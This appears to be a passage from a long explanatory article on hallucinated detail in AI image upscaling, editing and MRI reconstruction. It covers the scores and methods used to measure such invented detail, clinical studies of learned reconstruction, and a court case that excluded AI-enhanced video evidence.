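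An experiment with handwritten digits shows why the number of realistic originals that fit an input matters more than the number of lost pixels. Researchers blurred and shrank digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained a network to restore them. Without noise, the network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly and without hallucinations. Many arrangements of pixels fitted each input, but no two digits in the collection shrank to exactly the same image. With noise, different digits could fit the same input, and the network made errors such as turning a 4 into a 9. More noise led to more of these errors.

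The theorems assume that the forward model is known and the noise is limited. This is reasonable for a scanner or a satellite, but a photograph that has passed through several messaging apps may have an unknown history of compression and resizing. The results also depend on which pictures count as realistic and on how one measures the distance between them. Iagaru and colleagues usually measured distance only within a chosen region, because an error in a small detail almost disappears in an average over the whole picture. No general method can guarantee that a model's outputs are realistic.

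Even where the assumptions hold, the theorems don't give the hallucination rate of any particular model. They show that some compatible original would make the output wrong, but the actual original may be a different one. If a compatible original is extremely rare, a model may almost never encounter it. A badly trained model can also invent things that the input clearly rules out, and the upper limit doesn't apply to it. Researchers still have to compare a model's outputs with references to find out how often it is wrong.

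### Estimating the limits without a reference

Iagaru and colleagues also provide two algorithms for estimating the diameter of the feasible set when nobody has the true original. Both need a collection of other realistic originals. One algorithm passes each picture in the collection through the forward model and keeps those whose result matches the input to within the noise. The other finds the two kept pictures that differ most. Any model's worst-case error on that input is at least half the distance between these two pictures. A person can also look at them and judge whether the difference matters.

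The collection will usually lack some realistic pictures, so the estimate can be too low but not too high. The estimate approaches the true diameter as the collection grows, provided every kind of realistic picture has some chance of being included. An incomplete collection still gives a valid lower limit on the worst-case error, but not a safe upper limit on the size of false details.

The researchers tried this on satellite images, where the task was to increase the resolution from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5. They had only 179 pairs of images, and two whole images were very unlikely to match, so they cut them into more than 160,000 small patches and searched those for matches. One match put farmland in the middle of a forest, which is improbable but fits the low-resolution input. A diffusion model's worst-case errors came close to the calculated minimum. Its outputs seemed to lie near the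 middle of the possible originals, so they contained less invented detail but were also less sharp. The search failed on a collection of more than 16,500 brain scan images because no two produced similar enough inputs.

Users can test such cases by hand when the forward model is linear, as averaging pixels is. A user chooses a detail, such as a building or a cyst, removes the part of it that would show up in the input, and blends the rest into the model's output. If the new picture still looks realistic, the input doesn't determine whether the detail was there. If the detail no longer looks realistic, the input does contain evidence about it, and the user can trust an output on that point if it is realistic and consistent with the input.

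In one satellite image, the test showed that the input did not contain enough information to tell whether some buildings were in good condition. Trying to erase a group of houses from another image only blurred them, so the input did contain evidence that they existed. In a brain scan made from about an eighth of the usual measurements, the researchers could add a small, realistic-looking cyst that barely affected the input. The model they tested then restored the scan without the cyst, so a real cyst there would have been hidden too. A larger mass changed noticeably when they removed the part visible to the scanner, so the measurements did contain evidence of it.

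## Measuring invented detail in upscaled pictures

When researchers test an upscaling model on pictures they have shrunk themselves, they can compare each output with the original. Comparing thousands of pictures by eye is slow, so they rely on automatic scores. The most common scores are good at detecting noise and blur, but a realistic face can score highly even if it doesn't look like the person in the original.

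### What the standard scores measure

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the mean squared error between the pixels of the output and those of the reference. For pixel values from 0 to 255, the formula is:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

The result is in decibels, and higher is better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) also works on pixels, but it compares brightness, contrast and the pattern of light and dark within small windows. Identical pictures have an SSIM of 1.

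Learned similarity scores compare features instead of pixels. LPIPS passes both pictures through a neural network trained to recognise objects, then measures how much the network's internal responses differ. DISTS works similarly but compares texture separately from structure, so two different patches of grass can count as close. For both, a lower score means a closer match.

MUSIQ is a network trained on people's ratings of photographs to predict how good a picture looks. It scores an upscaled picture without comparing it to a reference, so it can't detect when the upscaler has given someone the wrong face.

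These scores can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pictures. In *Hallucination Score*, Ren and colleagues tested several methods on 3,000 small pictures. The table compares bicubic enlargement, a simple formula that blends neighbouring pixels, with SeeSR, a diffusion model. The last row is their own measure of invented detail.

| Score | Bicubic enlargement | SeeSR |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is better) | 25.04 | 23.68 |
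| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.634 | 0.604 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.704 | 0.319 |
| DISTS (lower is better) | 0.337 | 0.197 |
| MUSIQ (higher is better) | 19.86 | 68.67 |
| Hallucination Score (5 means none) | 4.67 | 2.99 |

The blurred pictures get better pixel scores here, but that isn't always the case. Suppose a blurred portrait is wrong by 8 grey levels at every pixel. Its mean squared error is 64, and its PSNR is 30.1 decibels. A sharp version is perfect except for the eyes, which belong to someone else. They cover 1% of the picture and are wrong by 60 levels. The sharp version's mean squared error is 36, so its PSNR is higher, at 32.6 decibels. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) shows real cases of this in brain scans and photographs of manufactured objects, where outputs with false details scored better on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS than slightly blurred but correct ones.

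### A judge model that looks for hallucinations

Ren and colleagues wanted a score to follow their definition of hallucination. They count content as hallucinated if degrading it could not produce the input, or if it differs from the reference in a way that looks noticeably wrong.

The judge model is GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that accepts pictures. It receives the input, the output and the reference, with written instructions to look for additions that change the meaning of the scene or look jarring, such as new objects, distorted faces or unreadable text. It should ignore blur and missing detail, which are understandable when the input is poor. It returns a score from 1 (significant hallucinations) to 5 (none) and a short explanation. In one case it gave a 1 because a framed portrait of a dog had turned into a different picture.

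The instructions don't fully match the definition because they don't include checking whether the output could degrade into the input. The judge is also told to ignore missing detail, which could lead it to overlook people who have vanished from the background. The researchers list such disappearances among the more severe hallucinations.

To test GPT-4o as a judge, the researchers asked 11 people to rate 276 outputs on the same scale, 92 from each of three diffusion models. GPT-4o's marks differed from the average human mark about as much as an individual rater's did. The rank correlation between GPT-4o and the human average was 0.54, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The researchers caution that a correlation from so few pictures shows a trend rather than an exact value. When they ran GPT-4o six times on 3,000 outputs, its marks barely changed, which rules out erratic marking but not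 a mistake repeated every time.

They then used GPT-4o's marks on 12,000 outputs to assess other measures. MUSIQ correlated negatively with the marks, meaning that better-looking pictures tended to contain slightly more hallucination. Features from DINO, a network that learns from pictures alone, and CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, agreed best with the marks, though their correlations were at most 0.35. Both respond to what a picture shows as well as to its fine texture. They also take less computation to run than a judge model and are easier to use as a training signal.

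### Questions drawn from both pictures

A single mark doesn't reveal how much each error contributed to it. Ryou and colleagues designed VHA (2026) to build the score from many small comparisons:

1. A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, lists what it can see in the reference: the scene, up to four objects, up to four pieces of text, and three details each of colour, shape and texture. It makes a separate list for the output.
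2. For each item, it writes a question and an answer of one to three words.
3. It calculates how probable each answer is when it sees the reference, when it sees the output, and when it sees no picture. A program subtracts the last figure from the other two, on a logarithmic scale, so that an answer anyone could guess from the question earns little credit.
4. The program compares the results for the two pictures and averages the differences.

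Suppose a shop sign reads "Bakery" in the reference and "Bankers" in the output. A question drawn from the reference has the answer "Bakery", which scores 4 with the reference and 1 with the output. The drop of 3 indicates that the upscaling lost or altered something. A question drawn from the output has the answer "Bankers", which scores 3.5 with the output and 0.5 with the reference. This drop, also 3, indicates an unsupported addition. To reduce false alarms, VHA ignores the first 0.5 of any drop in this direction, which leaves 2.5. If each picture produced ten questions and all the other answers matched, the total would be 3/10 + 2.5/10 = 0.55, with a higher total meaning more hallucination.

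The method can underestimate losses, because an answer that fits the output better than it fits the reference subtracts from the total. A clearer rendering of one object can therefore partly hide the loss of another.

Ryou and colleagues had 200 people rate 540 outputs, collecting about 20 ratings per output, and told them to ignore differences in sharpness or noise alone. The table shows these results beside the correlations from *Hallucination Score*.

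| Measure | Correlation with GPT-4o's marks (12,000 outputs) | Correlation with people's ratings (540 outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error or PSNR | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| SSIM | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| LPIPS | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| DISTS | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| MUSIQ | −0.23 | −0.01 |
| DINO features | 0.26 to 0.33 | 0.08 |
| CLIP features | 0.31 to 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Hallucination Score prompt | | 0.54 |
| VHA | | 0.62 |
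| VHA+ | | 0.66 |

The two studies agree that CLIP does better than the standard scores but disagree about DINO. They used different versions of it, and Ryou and colleagues tested only its summary of the whole picture, while Ren and colleagues got better results with features from individual patches. Agreement with GPT-4o is also not the same as agreement with people. The comparison between VHA and the Hallucination Score prompt is limited too, because Ryou and colleagues ran both on Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model, rather than on GPT-4o.

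Using questions drawn from both the reference and the output worked better than using either set alone. The correlation was 0.52 with questions from the reference only and 0.47 with questions from the output only. Questions about scenes, objects and text had a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.20 for questions about colour, shape and texture, so the raters seem to have cared mostly about what the picture showed.

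VHA takes 101 seconds per pair of pictures on one graphics card, compared with 17 milliseconds for VHA+, a DINO network that the researchers trained to predict VHA scores directly. They trained it on 40,000 photographs that they shrank and enlarged again at various settings. VHA+ agrees with people slightly better than VHA, perhaps because training on many examples evens out the errors in individual questions, but unlike VHA, it can't show which detail is wrong. The researchers' chosen settings were at or near the best on the same 540 outputs, which may make the results look slightly better than they should. Other thresholds still gave VHA correlations between 0.59 and 0.62.

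### Locating unreliable detail with conformal prediction

In *CHEM*, Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) try to show where in a picture a model is prone to hallucinate. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's past errors into a margin of error for its next prediction.

Suppose a model has predicted the brightness of one pixel in nine pictures with known references, and its errors were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 20 grey levels. For an interval that includes the true value 80% of the time, the method uses the eighth smallest error, which is 9. If the model predicts 140 for a tenth picture, the interval runs from 131 to 149. The tenth error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all ten, so it has an 80% chance of being 9 or less.

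The guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works or how its errors are distributed. But it requires the new picture to be an independent draw from the same source as the others, so intervals based on landscapes may fail for portraits. It also holds only on average over many pictures, so the 20% of intervals that miss could be concentrated in the hardest cases, such as small faces.

CHEM applies this method to wavelet coefficients, numbers that measure how strongly a pattern of a certain size and direction appears at a certain place. An invented edge stands out because it affects a few coefficients strongly, whereas noise affects many weakly. The researchers calibrate a 99% interval around the model's prediction for each coefficient. The coefficient scores zero if the reference's value falls inside the interval, and otherwise scores the distance to it, up to a fixed limit. The model's overall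 score is the average across coefficients, and the highest-scoring ones can be mapped back onto the picture.

In a test of fourfold upscaling, the diffusion method DPS did well on average squared error but badly on CHEM, especially in its worst cases. Another model, RAM, did poorly on squared error but was among the best on CHEM. On one output, the map highlighted a blob that wasn't in the reference and a bent black line that the model had straightened.

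These intervals came from only 200 small patches cut from 50 pictures. At 99% coverage, they depend on the few largest errors among those patches, and patches from the same picture are not fully independent. CHEM also measures each model against its own usual errors, so a model that often invents detail will have wide intervals and could score better than one that rarely invents detail but occasionally makes a large mistake.

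### When there is no reference

The family enlarging the grandmother's face has no reference, so it can't calculate any of these scores except MUSIQ. It can shrink the output and compare it with the input, but this detects only content that contradicts the input. A developer could supply conformal intervals for a new picture, because calculating them requires references only for earlier pictures. The family could tell from a wide interval that a detail is uncertain, but not whether it is wrong.

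Kim and colleagues trained a detector of false detail that doesn't need a reference image. To get examples with known errors, they used a diffusion model to insert false structures at chosen places in brain scans. They report that its training carried over to errors in real restorations. They note that without a reference, it takes knowledge of the subject to recognise a false detail that fits the input.

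The researchers created the training examples artificially because human labels were unreliable. When two experts marked the hallucinated patches in 50 images, their agreement was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Averaging many ratings, as Ryou and colleagues did, gives a steadier target but hides such disagreements. For example, most raters might ignore a change in a leaf's veins that would mislead a botanist trying to identify the plant.

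Judge models leave this problem in place and add errors of their own. Li and colleagues point out that a judge can hallucinate while looking for hallucinations. VHA reduces this risk by discarding answers that its model rates as poorly supported by the picture they came from, but it would still count a confident misreading of a sign.

### Scoring the area outside an edit

Image editing is easier to check in one respect, because the input can serve as the reference wherever the request allows no change. *Agent Banana* (2026) notes that PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, when applied to whole pictures, penalise the requested change as much as unwanted ones. Benchmarks therefore mask the edited area and score the rest separately.

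*SatEdit* (2026) measures leakage, the change outside the mask divided by the change inside it. If repainting a door changes the door by 40 grey levels on average and the rest of the house by 2, the leakage is 0.05. *Edit-GRPO* (2026) calculates the share of pixels outside the edit that stay nearly the same, and the LPIPS for that area.

A bad mask can make these scores unreliable. Edit-GRPO's test discards pictures in which the mask covers less than 1% of the image, because the software has probably failed to find the edited object. Agent Banana builds its background mask from pixels that changed little, so a large unrequested change could be missed because it counts as part of the edit. *Beyond Plausibility* (2026) uses charts, slides, web pages and vector graphics, where the researchers can specify exactly what objects an edit should affect. It scores how well an editor preserves everything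 else. Over 1,740 edits, these scores ranged from 39 out of 100 for the early editor InstructPix2Pix to 92 for FLUX.1-Kontext, with GPT-Image-2 at 85. The benchmark scores the edit itself separately.

Some properties should survive inside the edited area too. A car that changes colour should keep its shape, so *GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares only the lightness of the pixels in that area. The researchers used such measurements to assemble training examples for a judge model that decides which of two edits better preserves the input. This model agreed with experts on 82% of 3,506 pairs, compared with 77% for GPT-5.1. They also found that judge models agree with people more often when comparing two edits than when scoring each one separately, which is a reason to be cautious about any score from 1 to 5.

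Small changes can also build up when someone edits the same picture repeatedly. *ACEdit* (2026) tests ten edits in a row, because earlier benchmarks stopped at three to five. After the tenth edit, a judge gave the unmodified editing model 3.03 out of 5 for avoiding unrequested changes and gave the version designed to limit drift 3.85.

Pixel scores and AI judges can disagree about whether an edit has damaged a picture. In *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing*, Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin (2026) had editing models work from a written description, without the input picture, for six of their fifty steps. With one model, SSIM, a pixel score, fell significantly outside the mask, from 0.939 to 0.899, while GPT-4.1's preservation mark fell from 8.70 to 8.54 out of 10, which was not significant. The researchers think the cause is slight shifts in position, which lower SSIM sharply but are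 hard to see, and they trust the judge more. But they did not test either measure against people's judgements, and a judge that tolerates slight shifts might also miss the smoothing of someone's skin.

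## False structures in reconstructed medical scans

A false detail in a medical scan can hide a disease or lead to treatment for one the patient doesn't have. Researchers have studied this problem closely in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), where AI software now fills in data the scanner didn't collect.

### Why scanners collect less data than an image needs

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, the patterns of light and dark that add up to an image, rather than recording the body pixel by pixel. Low frequencies carry the broad shapes, and high frequencies carry edges and fine detail. Specialists call the full grid of these measurements k-space. Once the scanner has filled the grid, a standard calculation called the inverse Fourier transform turns it into an image (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025, *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*).

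Filling the grid takes time because the scanner collects the data line by line. Long scans are uncomfortable, and the image blurs if the patient moves. Hospitals can shorten a scan by skipping lines. At fourfold acceleration, the scanner collects only a quarter of them. If the software puts zeros in the gaps, the image contains overlapping ghost copies of the body.

Modern scanners recover some of the missing information by using several receiving coils, each of which picks up the signal from a different position. At high accelerations many images still fit the measurements, and the software has to choose one. Most methods look for the image *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

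‖*Ax* − *y*‖² + *λR*(*x*)

*A* is the forward model and *y* is the set of measurements, so the first term is the mismatch between the measurements *A* predicts for an image and the actual ones. *R* penalises images that don't look like a scan, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty. In classical methods, experts write *R* by hand, for example to favour images that a few numbers can describe. In learned methods, a neural network learns what a scan should look like from thousands of complete scans.

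*Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) reports that many of the best networks alternate between two steps. One brings the image closer to the measurements, and the other uses a neural network to remove noise and ghosting. The measurements constrain the network only at the frequencies the scanner collected. The skipped frequencies lie largely in the null space, so a small blood vessel that shows up mainly there can appear or vanish without contradicting the data.

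### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

New York University and Facebook AI Research ran a public competition in 2020 to test how well learned methods could reconstruct brain scans. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 entries from eight groups. The organisers gave teams most of the 7,299 complete clinical scans for training and removed lines from the other 894 to imitate faster scanning.

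The competition had three tracks. The table shows one false structure from each.

| Track | Task | False structure in one finalist's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | Reconstruct Siemens scans from a quarter of the data | A blood vessel, possibly prompted by surgical staples |
| Eightfold | Reconstruct Siemens scans from an eighth of the data | A bright line resembling a cleft filled with fluid |
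| Transfer | Reconstruct GE and Philips scans from a quarter of the data, after training only on Siemens scans | A groove in the brain's surface, or a prominent vessel |

The three teams with the highest structural similarity (SSIM) scores in each track became finalists. Six radiologists with 9 to 16 years of experience then compared the finalists' reconstructions with the complete scans for six cases per track. They ranked the reconstructions by how well they showed the disease, without knowing which team had made each image.

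The company AIRS Medical won all three tracks. In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the radiologists' best average rating, so SSIM was a reasonable guide to overall quality. But it was a poor guide to false structures, because reconstructions with false vessels and grooves also had high scores.

A false vessel barely lowers SSIM because SSIM is an average over the whole image. Suppose the vessel spoils the score at 100 of the 102,400 positions in an image of 320 by 320 pixels. Even if the score at those positions fell from 0.96 to zero, the average would drop by only about 0.001, the same as the gap between the second and third highest scores in the fourfold track. Another team lost about 0.3 because it had made the air around the head almost black where the reference contained faint noise, a difference no doctor would care about. Several finalists had also trained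 their networks to maximise SSIM, so the training barely penalised errors like the false vessel.

Several radiologists said none of the images in the eightfold and transfer tracks would be acceptable in practice. Muckley and colleagues knew of no automatic method for detecting hallucinations at the time, and called for research into developing one.

Other researchers have tried to provoke failures with adversarial tests, which search for the tiny change to a scanner's measurements that most damages the output. In 2020, Antun and colleagues used such tests to show that changes too small to see could produce many kinds of artefact, meaning image features that don't come from the body. Real scanner noise isn't chosen to cause damage, and Muckley and colleagues note that some of the test changes are unrealistic. But the false vessels in their own competition came from unaltered scans of ordinary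 patients.

### Artefacts in a commercial product

Learned reconstruction has since become a standard product. Siemens Healthineers advertises 70% faster brain scans on its product page for *Deep Resolve*. One component, Deep Resolve Boost, reconstructs images directly from the scanner's raw data.

Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study that compared accelerated Deep Resolve Boost scans with standard ones. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases. In 95.7% of sequences (the separate series of images that make up an examination), it was at least as good as in the standard scan. But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, and existing artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. The new artefacts were often in the brainstem and the grey matter deep in the brain. The accelerated scans also showed some important regions less clearly, including the hippocampus, which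 is essential for memory.

The 84.8% figure covers new artefacts of every kind, many of which are easy to recognise as faults. The quoted results don't include a count of artefacts that a doctor might mistake for disease, but two patients' scans show that these can occur. In both, the accelerated image was slightly less noisy than the standard one but had new marks in the temporal lobes that resembled signs of disease. Other sequences from the same examinations confirmed that there were no lesions. The comparison also can't show how many artefacts came from the network rather than from collecting less data, because the accelerated scans differed from the standard ones in both respects.

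### What diagnostic studies can detect

Many studies have found that learned reconstruction preserves or improves diagnosis. These findings are reassuring only to the extent that the studies' methods would have revealed false structures.

In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) had a fairly good chance of noticing a false structure. Three readers looked for brain metastases, tumours that have spread from elsewhere in the body, in scans of 47 patients. Two other reviewers had already identified 117 metastases using other MRI sequences, medical records, and earlier and later scans. Those other images would have exposed most invented tumours, which would not appear in them.

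Asari and colleagues used the same raw data to compare two Canon products, an ordinary learned reconstruction and a newer one that also increases resolution. The newer one had a better overall detection score, 0.842 against 0.797, where 1 would be perfect. Readers reported 244 false positives with the newer product and 332 with the older one, and found nearly the same number of real metastases with each. This is good evidence for the newer product over the older one. But the study didn't include a conventional reconstruction, so it can't show whether either product does better or worse than software without a neural network.

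*Comparison of Deep-Learning-Based Reconstruction of Knee MRI with Conventional Sequences* (Husain, Belmustakov and colleagues, 2026) compared faster knee scans with conventional ones. The researchers scanned patients twice, once conventionally in 13 minutes and 27 seconds and once in about half that time, and processed the faster scans with SubtleMR, a program that cleans up finished images. Two radiologists compared the results for 43 patients and found no significant difference in diagnosis. Both saw more artefacts in one of the faster sequences, which the researchers attribute partly to its greater acceleration and partly to patients moving near the end of a long session. One of the researchers works for Subtle Medical, which makes SubtleMR.

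The radiologists rated the scans as non-diagnostic, equivocal or diagnostic. A scan showing a convincing but false ligament tear could be rated diagnostic, because it would appear to settle the question. The radiologists might have spotted such a tear when they viewed the two scans side by side, but the study had no independent evidence, such as surgical findings, to show which scan was right.

Both studies are also small. If software invents or hides something important in one patient in a hundred, a study of 43 patients has about a 65% chance of including no such case, and a study of 306 patients has about a 5% chance.

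Small studies are common in prostate imaging as well. Ursprung, Agrotis and colleagues (2025), in *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, reviewed 33 studies. The studies of T2-weighted imaging, the main anatomical sequence, had a median of 46 participants, and only six tested a clinical task such as finding cancer. Doctors mostly did about as well with learned reconstructions as with conventional ones, but AI detectors trained on conventional scans did worse with the learned reconstructions. Vendors developed the software used in 23 of the 33 studies, and the pattern of results suggested that unfavourable findings may have gone unpublished.

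Van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024) had the largest test group in that review, 306 patients, in *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*. They simulated fourfold acceleration and trained a network to repair the images. To avoid asking radiologists to read hundreds of scans, they had an AI detector look for the likely cancers that experts had outlined on the complete scans.

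The network raised the average SSIM from 0.68 to 0.78. It didn't significantly improve the detector's score, which was 1.29 without the network and 1.33 with it, compared with 1.58 on complete scans. When the researchers counted patients rather than individual lesions, the detector flagged 84% of those with a likely cancer on both the complete and the accelerated scans. But on the accelerated scans it wrongly flagged about 46 of every 100 patients without a likely cancer, up from 25. In one example it reported a lesion in the reconstruction that was absent from the complete scan, and in another it missed a lesion that it had found in the complete scan.

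This experiment probably exaggerates the danger to patients. Van Lohuizen and colleagues didn't retrain the detector, so its score may have dropped partly because the reconstructions differed from the images it was trained on. A radiologist checked 30 cases, and their agreement with the detector about which reconstructions had changed was weak at fourfold acceleration and moderate at eightfold. The researchers also worked from finished images because they had no raw data from the coils, which would have given the network more information. Even so, the results show that a large gain in visual quality can leave detection almost unchanged.

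### Three separate tests

A reconstruction method has to pass separate tests of image quality, lesion detection and invented structure. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the usual ways of testing scanners and concluded that none properly covers invented structure.

Quality tests measure noise, sharpness or similarity to a reference. Technicians often run them on phantoms, which are plastic objects containing simple shapes such as discs and bars. A network that reproduces a disc perfectly may still add a fold to a patient's bowel. Detection tests are closer to clinical work, but each covers a particular kind of lesion. A false groove in the brain's surface won't affect a count of metastases, though it could mislead a doctor looking for something else. A scan without invented structures may also fail the other tests,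 since it may be too noisy to show a small tumour.

Testing for invented structure requires comparing every part of a reconstruction with a complete scan, including parts where nobody expected a problem. Researchers have developed two ways to do this without having a doctor inspect every image.

### Hallucination maps

In 2021, Bhadra and colleagues proposed hallucination maps, which divide a reconstruction's error into a part that the measurements could have corrected and a part that lies in the null space.

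In the earlier two-pixel example, the original is (50, 150) and the input records only the mean, 100. Suppose a network returns (130, 90), which is wrong by +80 and −60. The output's mean is 110, so each pixel has an error of +10 that the network could have avoided by matching the recorded mean. The rest of the error, +70 and −70, lies in the null space, so it must come from what the network learned in training. In a simple single-coil MRI scan, the same division separates errors at the frequencies the scanner measured from errors at those it skipped.

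A developer can use the maps to decide what to fix. Errors in the measured part call for a better reconstruction procedure, while errors in the null space suggest that the training data were unsuitable, as when a network trained on scans of adults' brains reconstructs scans of children's.

Kc and colleagues describe practical drawbacks of the maps. Computing them requires the scanner's exact forward model, which developers often don't have, and a decomposition of it, which can take more memory than is available. Someone also has to decide how large an error must be to count as a false structure, and the right cut-off may differ between kinds of scan. The maps also need a complete scan as a reference, so they can be used to test software but not to check a patient's accelerated scan when it is taken.

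### Comparing patches frequency by frequency

Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, developed a method called scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC). It compares small patches of a reconstruction with the same patches of a complete scan, so a faithful background can't hide a local error as it does with SSIM. The method doesn't need the forward model.

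For each pair of patches, sFRC calculates the spatial frequencies and groups them into rings, from coarse patterns to fine ones. It then measures how well the patches agree in each ring *r*:

FRC(*r*) = Σ *F*₁(*q*) *F̄*₂(*q*) / √(Σ |*F*₁(*q*)|² × Σ |*F*₂(*q*)|²)

*F*₁ and *F*₂ are the Fourier transforms of the two patches, the bar marks the complex conjugate, and each sum covers all frequencies *q* in the ring. The result is 1 if the patches contain the same pattern at that level of detail and close to 0 if their patterns are unrelated.

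Even faithful patches agree less at the highest frequencies, because noise dominates there. In a patch with a hallucination, agreement drops at lower frequencies, so sFRC records the frequency at which the correlation falls below a fixed level. Kc and colleagues set this level at 0.5 for computed tomography (CT), which builds images from X-rays, and 0.75 for MRI.

The researchers then use known hallucinations to set the frequency below which a drop in correlation is suspicious. Suppose experts mark three false structures, and the correlation in those patches drops below the level at 24%, 29% and 31% of the highest frequency in the image. The researchers would set the threshold just above 31%. In new images, sFRC would then flag a patch where the correlation drops below the level at 27%, but not one where this happens at 40%.

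For CT, the researchers consulted a medical officer and marked false indentations, distorted tissue and plaque-like spots in five images. For MRI, they used one of the hallucination maps instead of expert marks. Both thresholds ended up at about a third of the highest frequency. With these settings, sFRC also found kinds of error that nobody had marked. In one CT image, the network had turned fat into air, a serious mistake because radiologists look for even small amounts of air where there shouldn't be any.

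The table shows the share of patches that sFRC flagged. U-Net is a widely used neural network, and total variation is a classical method that favours areas of even brightness. SRGAN is a network used here to enlarge CT images to four times their width and height.

| Task | Method | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MRI, complete data | Inverse Fourier transform | 1.0% |
| MRI, half the data | Inverse Fourier transform | 11.2% |
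| MRI, a third of the data | Inverse Fourier transform | 30.6% |
| MRI, a third of the data | U-Net | 21.9% |
| MRI, a third of the data | Total variation | 21.4% |
| CT, images like those in training | SRGAN | 3.7% |
| CT, sharper images than in training | SRGAN | 6.5% |

Total variation, a classical method based on a rule that experts wrote by hand, distorted or erased anatomy about as often as the neural network U-Net. sFRC flagged 42 of 196 patches from total variation and 43 from U-Net, so replacing AI with older software would not have solved the problem. However, the comparison used only four brain scans, and U-Net was at a disadvantage because the scans were of children and it had learned from scans of adults.

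A newer CT network scored higher than SRGAN on PSNR and SSIM, yet sFRC flagged slightly more of its patches, 4.2% on familiar images and 7.5% on sharper ones. Kc and colleagues say the increase could be due to false alarms or more hallucinations.

These percentages are not rates of invented anatomy, because sFRC also flags missing detail. When the researchers enlarged the CT images with a simple formula that only blurs, sFRC flagged more than a third of the patches. The rates also depend on the threshold. For CT, all the results and the five images used to set the threshold came from one patient. The flags are more useful as a list of places to inspect. When a medical officer reviewed the flagged patches in the MRI scans, almost all contained some anomaly. sFRC and the hallucination maps mostly agreed on where the problems were, but both missed some altered grooves in the brain.

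### Regulators and hospitals

In the United States, authorisations of AI software for reconstructing and processing medical images have grown by about 25% a year since 2018, according to Kc and colleagues. SubtleMR, the program in the knee study, has FDA clearance, which generally requires a maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Equivalence doesn't show that either product is free of invented structures, unless the tests look for them.

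Kc and colleagues suggest that developers use sFRC as a routine laboratory test, alongside the existing tests for resolution and noise. Their article gives their own views, not FDA policy, so it doesn't require developers to report a hallucination rate.

Hospitals therefore have reason to check these tools themselves. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, warn that lesions can appear or disappear at very high accelerations, and urge radiologists and health systems to evaluate the tools critically. Before adopting a faster protocol, a hospital could scan some patients with both the current protocol and the new one, and have radiologists look for differences in anatomy instead of rating the images. For an individual patient, a radiologist can check whether a suspicious mark also appears in the other sequences, as happened with the false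 marks in the temporal lobes. This works less well for a lesion that the software has erased, because the radiologist has no mark to check.

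## Enhanced footage as evidence and as historical record

Lawyers and police officers often have one poor recording and strong reasons to want a better one. They cannot film a shooting again, whereas a radiologist who doubts a mark on a scan can check another sequence or repeat the examination. More than 80% of US court cases depend to some degree on video, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025), and the courts lack clear guidelines for using it.

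### State v. Puloka

In 2021 a gunman killed three people and hurt three others outside a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington. A bystander recorded about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. King County prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three counts of murder, and he claimed self-defence. Casebriefs' summary of *State v. Puloka* says the defence wanted to use the clip to show him trying to calm the situation before he fired.

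The clip was blurry and blocky, so the defence hired Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and filmmaker, to improve it. He ran it through Topaz Video AI, a commercial upscaling program, and then Adobe Premiere Pro. According to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video in Des Moines sports bar*, he enhanced seven videos in all. In court, he said he had no forensic training and didn't know what videos the developers had trained the software on or whether it used generative AI. He also agreed that the software's algorithms were opaque and proprietary.

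The state called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about equally often for each side in earlier cases. He said the program had produced about sixteen pixels for every one in the original, using a method that no forensic video expert had reviewed. It had also changed the shape and colour of objects. A compressed video stores only some frames as complete pictures and builds the rest from changes to earlier or later frames. Analysts use traces of the compression to tell the two kinds of frame apart, which helps them judge whether an edge was in front of the camera at that instant or carried over from another frame. The program had removed those traces, so analysts could not do this with the enhanced version.

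On 29 March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video. Washington courts apply the test from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 federal decision, which requires anyone offering evidence from a novel technique to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique. The result depended heavily on the judge's ruling that this community was forensic video analysts, not the video producers who use Topaz for commercial and entertainment work. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports his finding that these analysts had not peer-reviewed the software, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The defence had found no appellate decision or publication that approved such video for use at trial.

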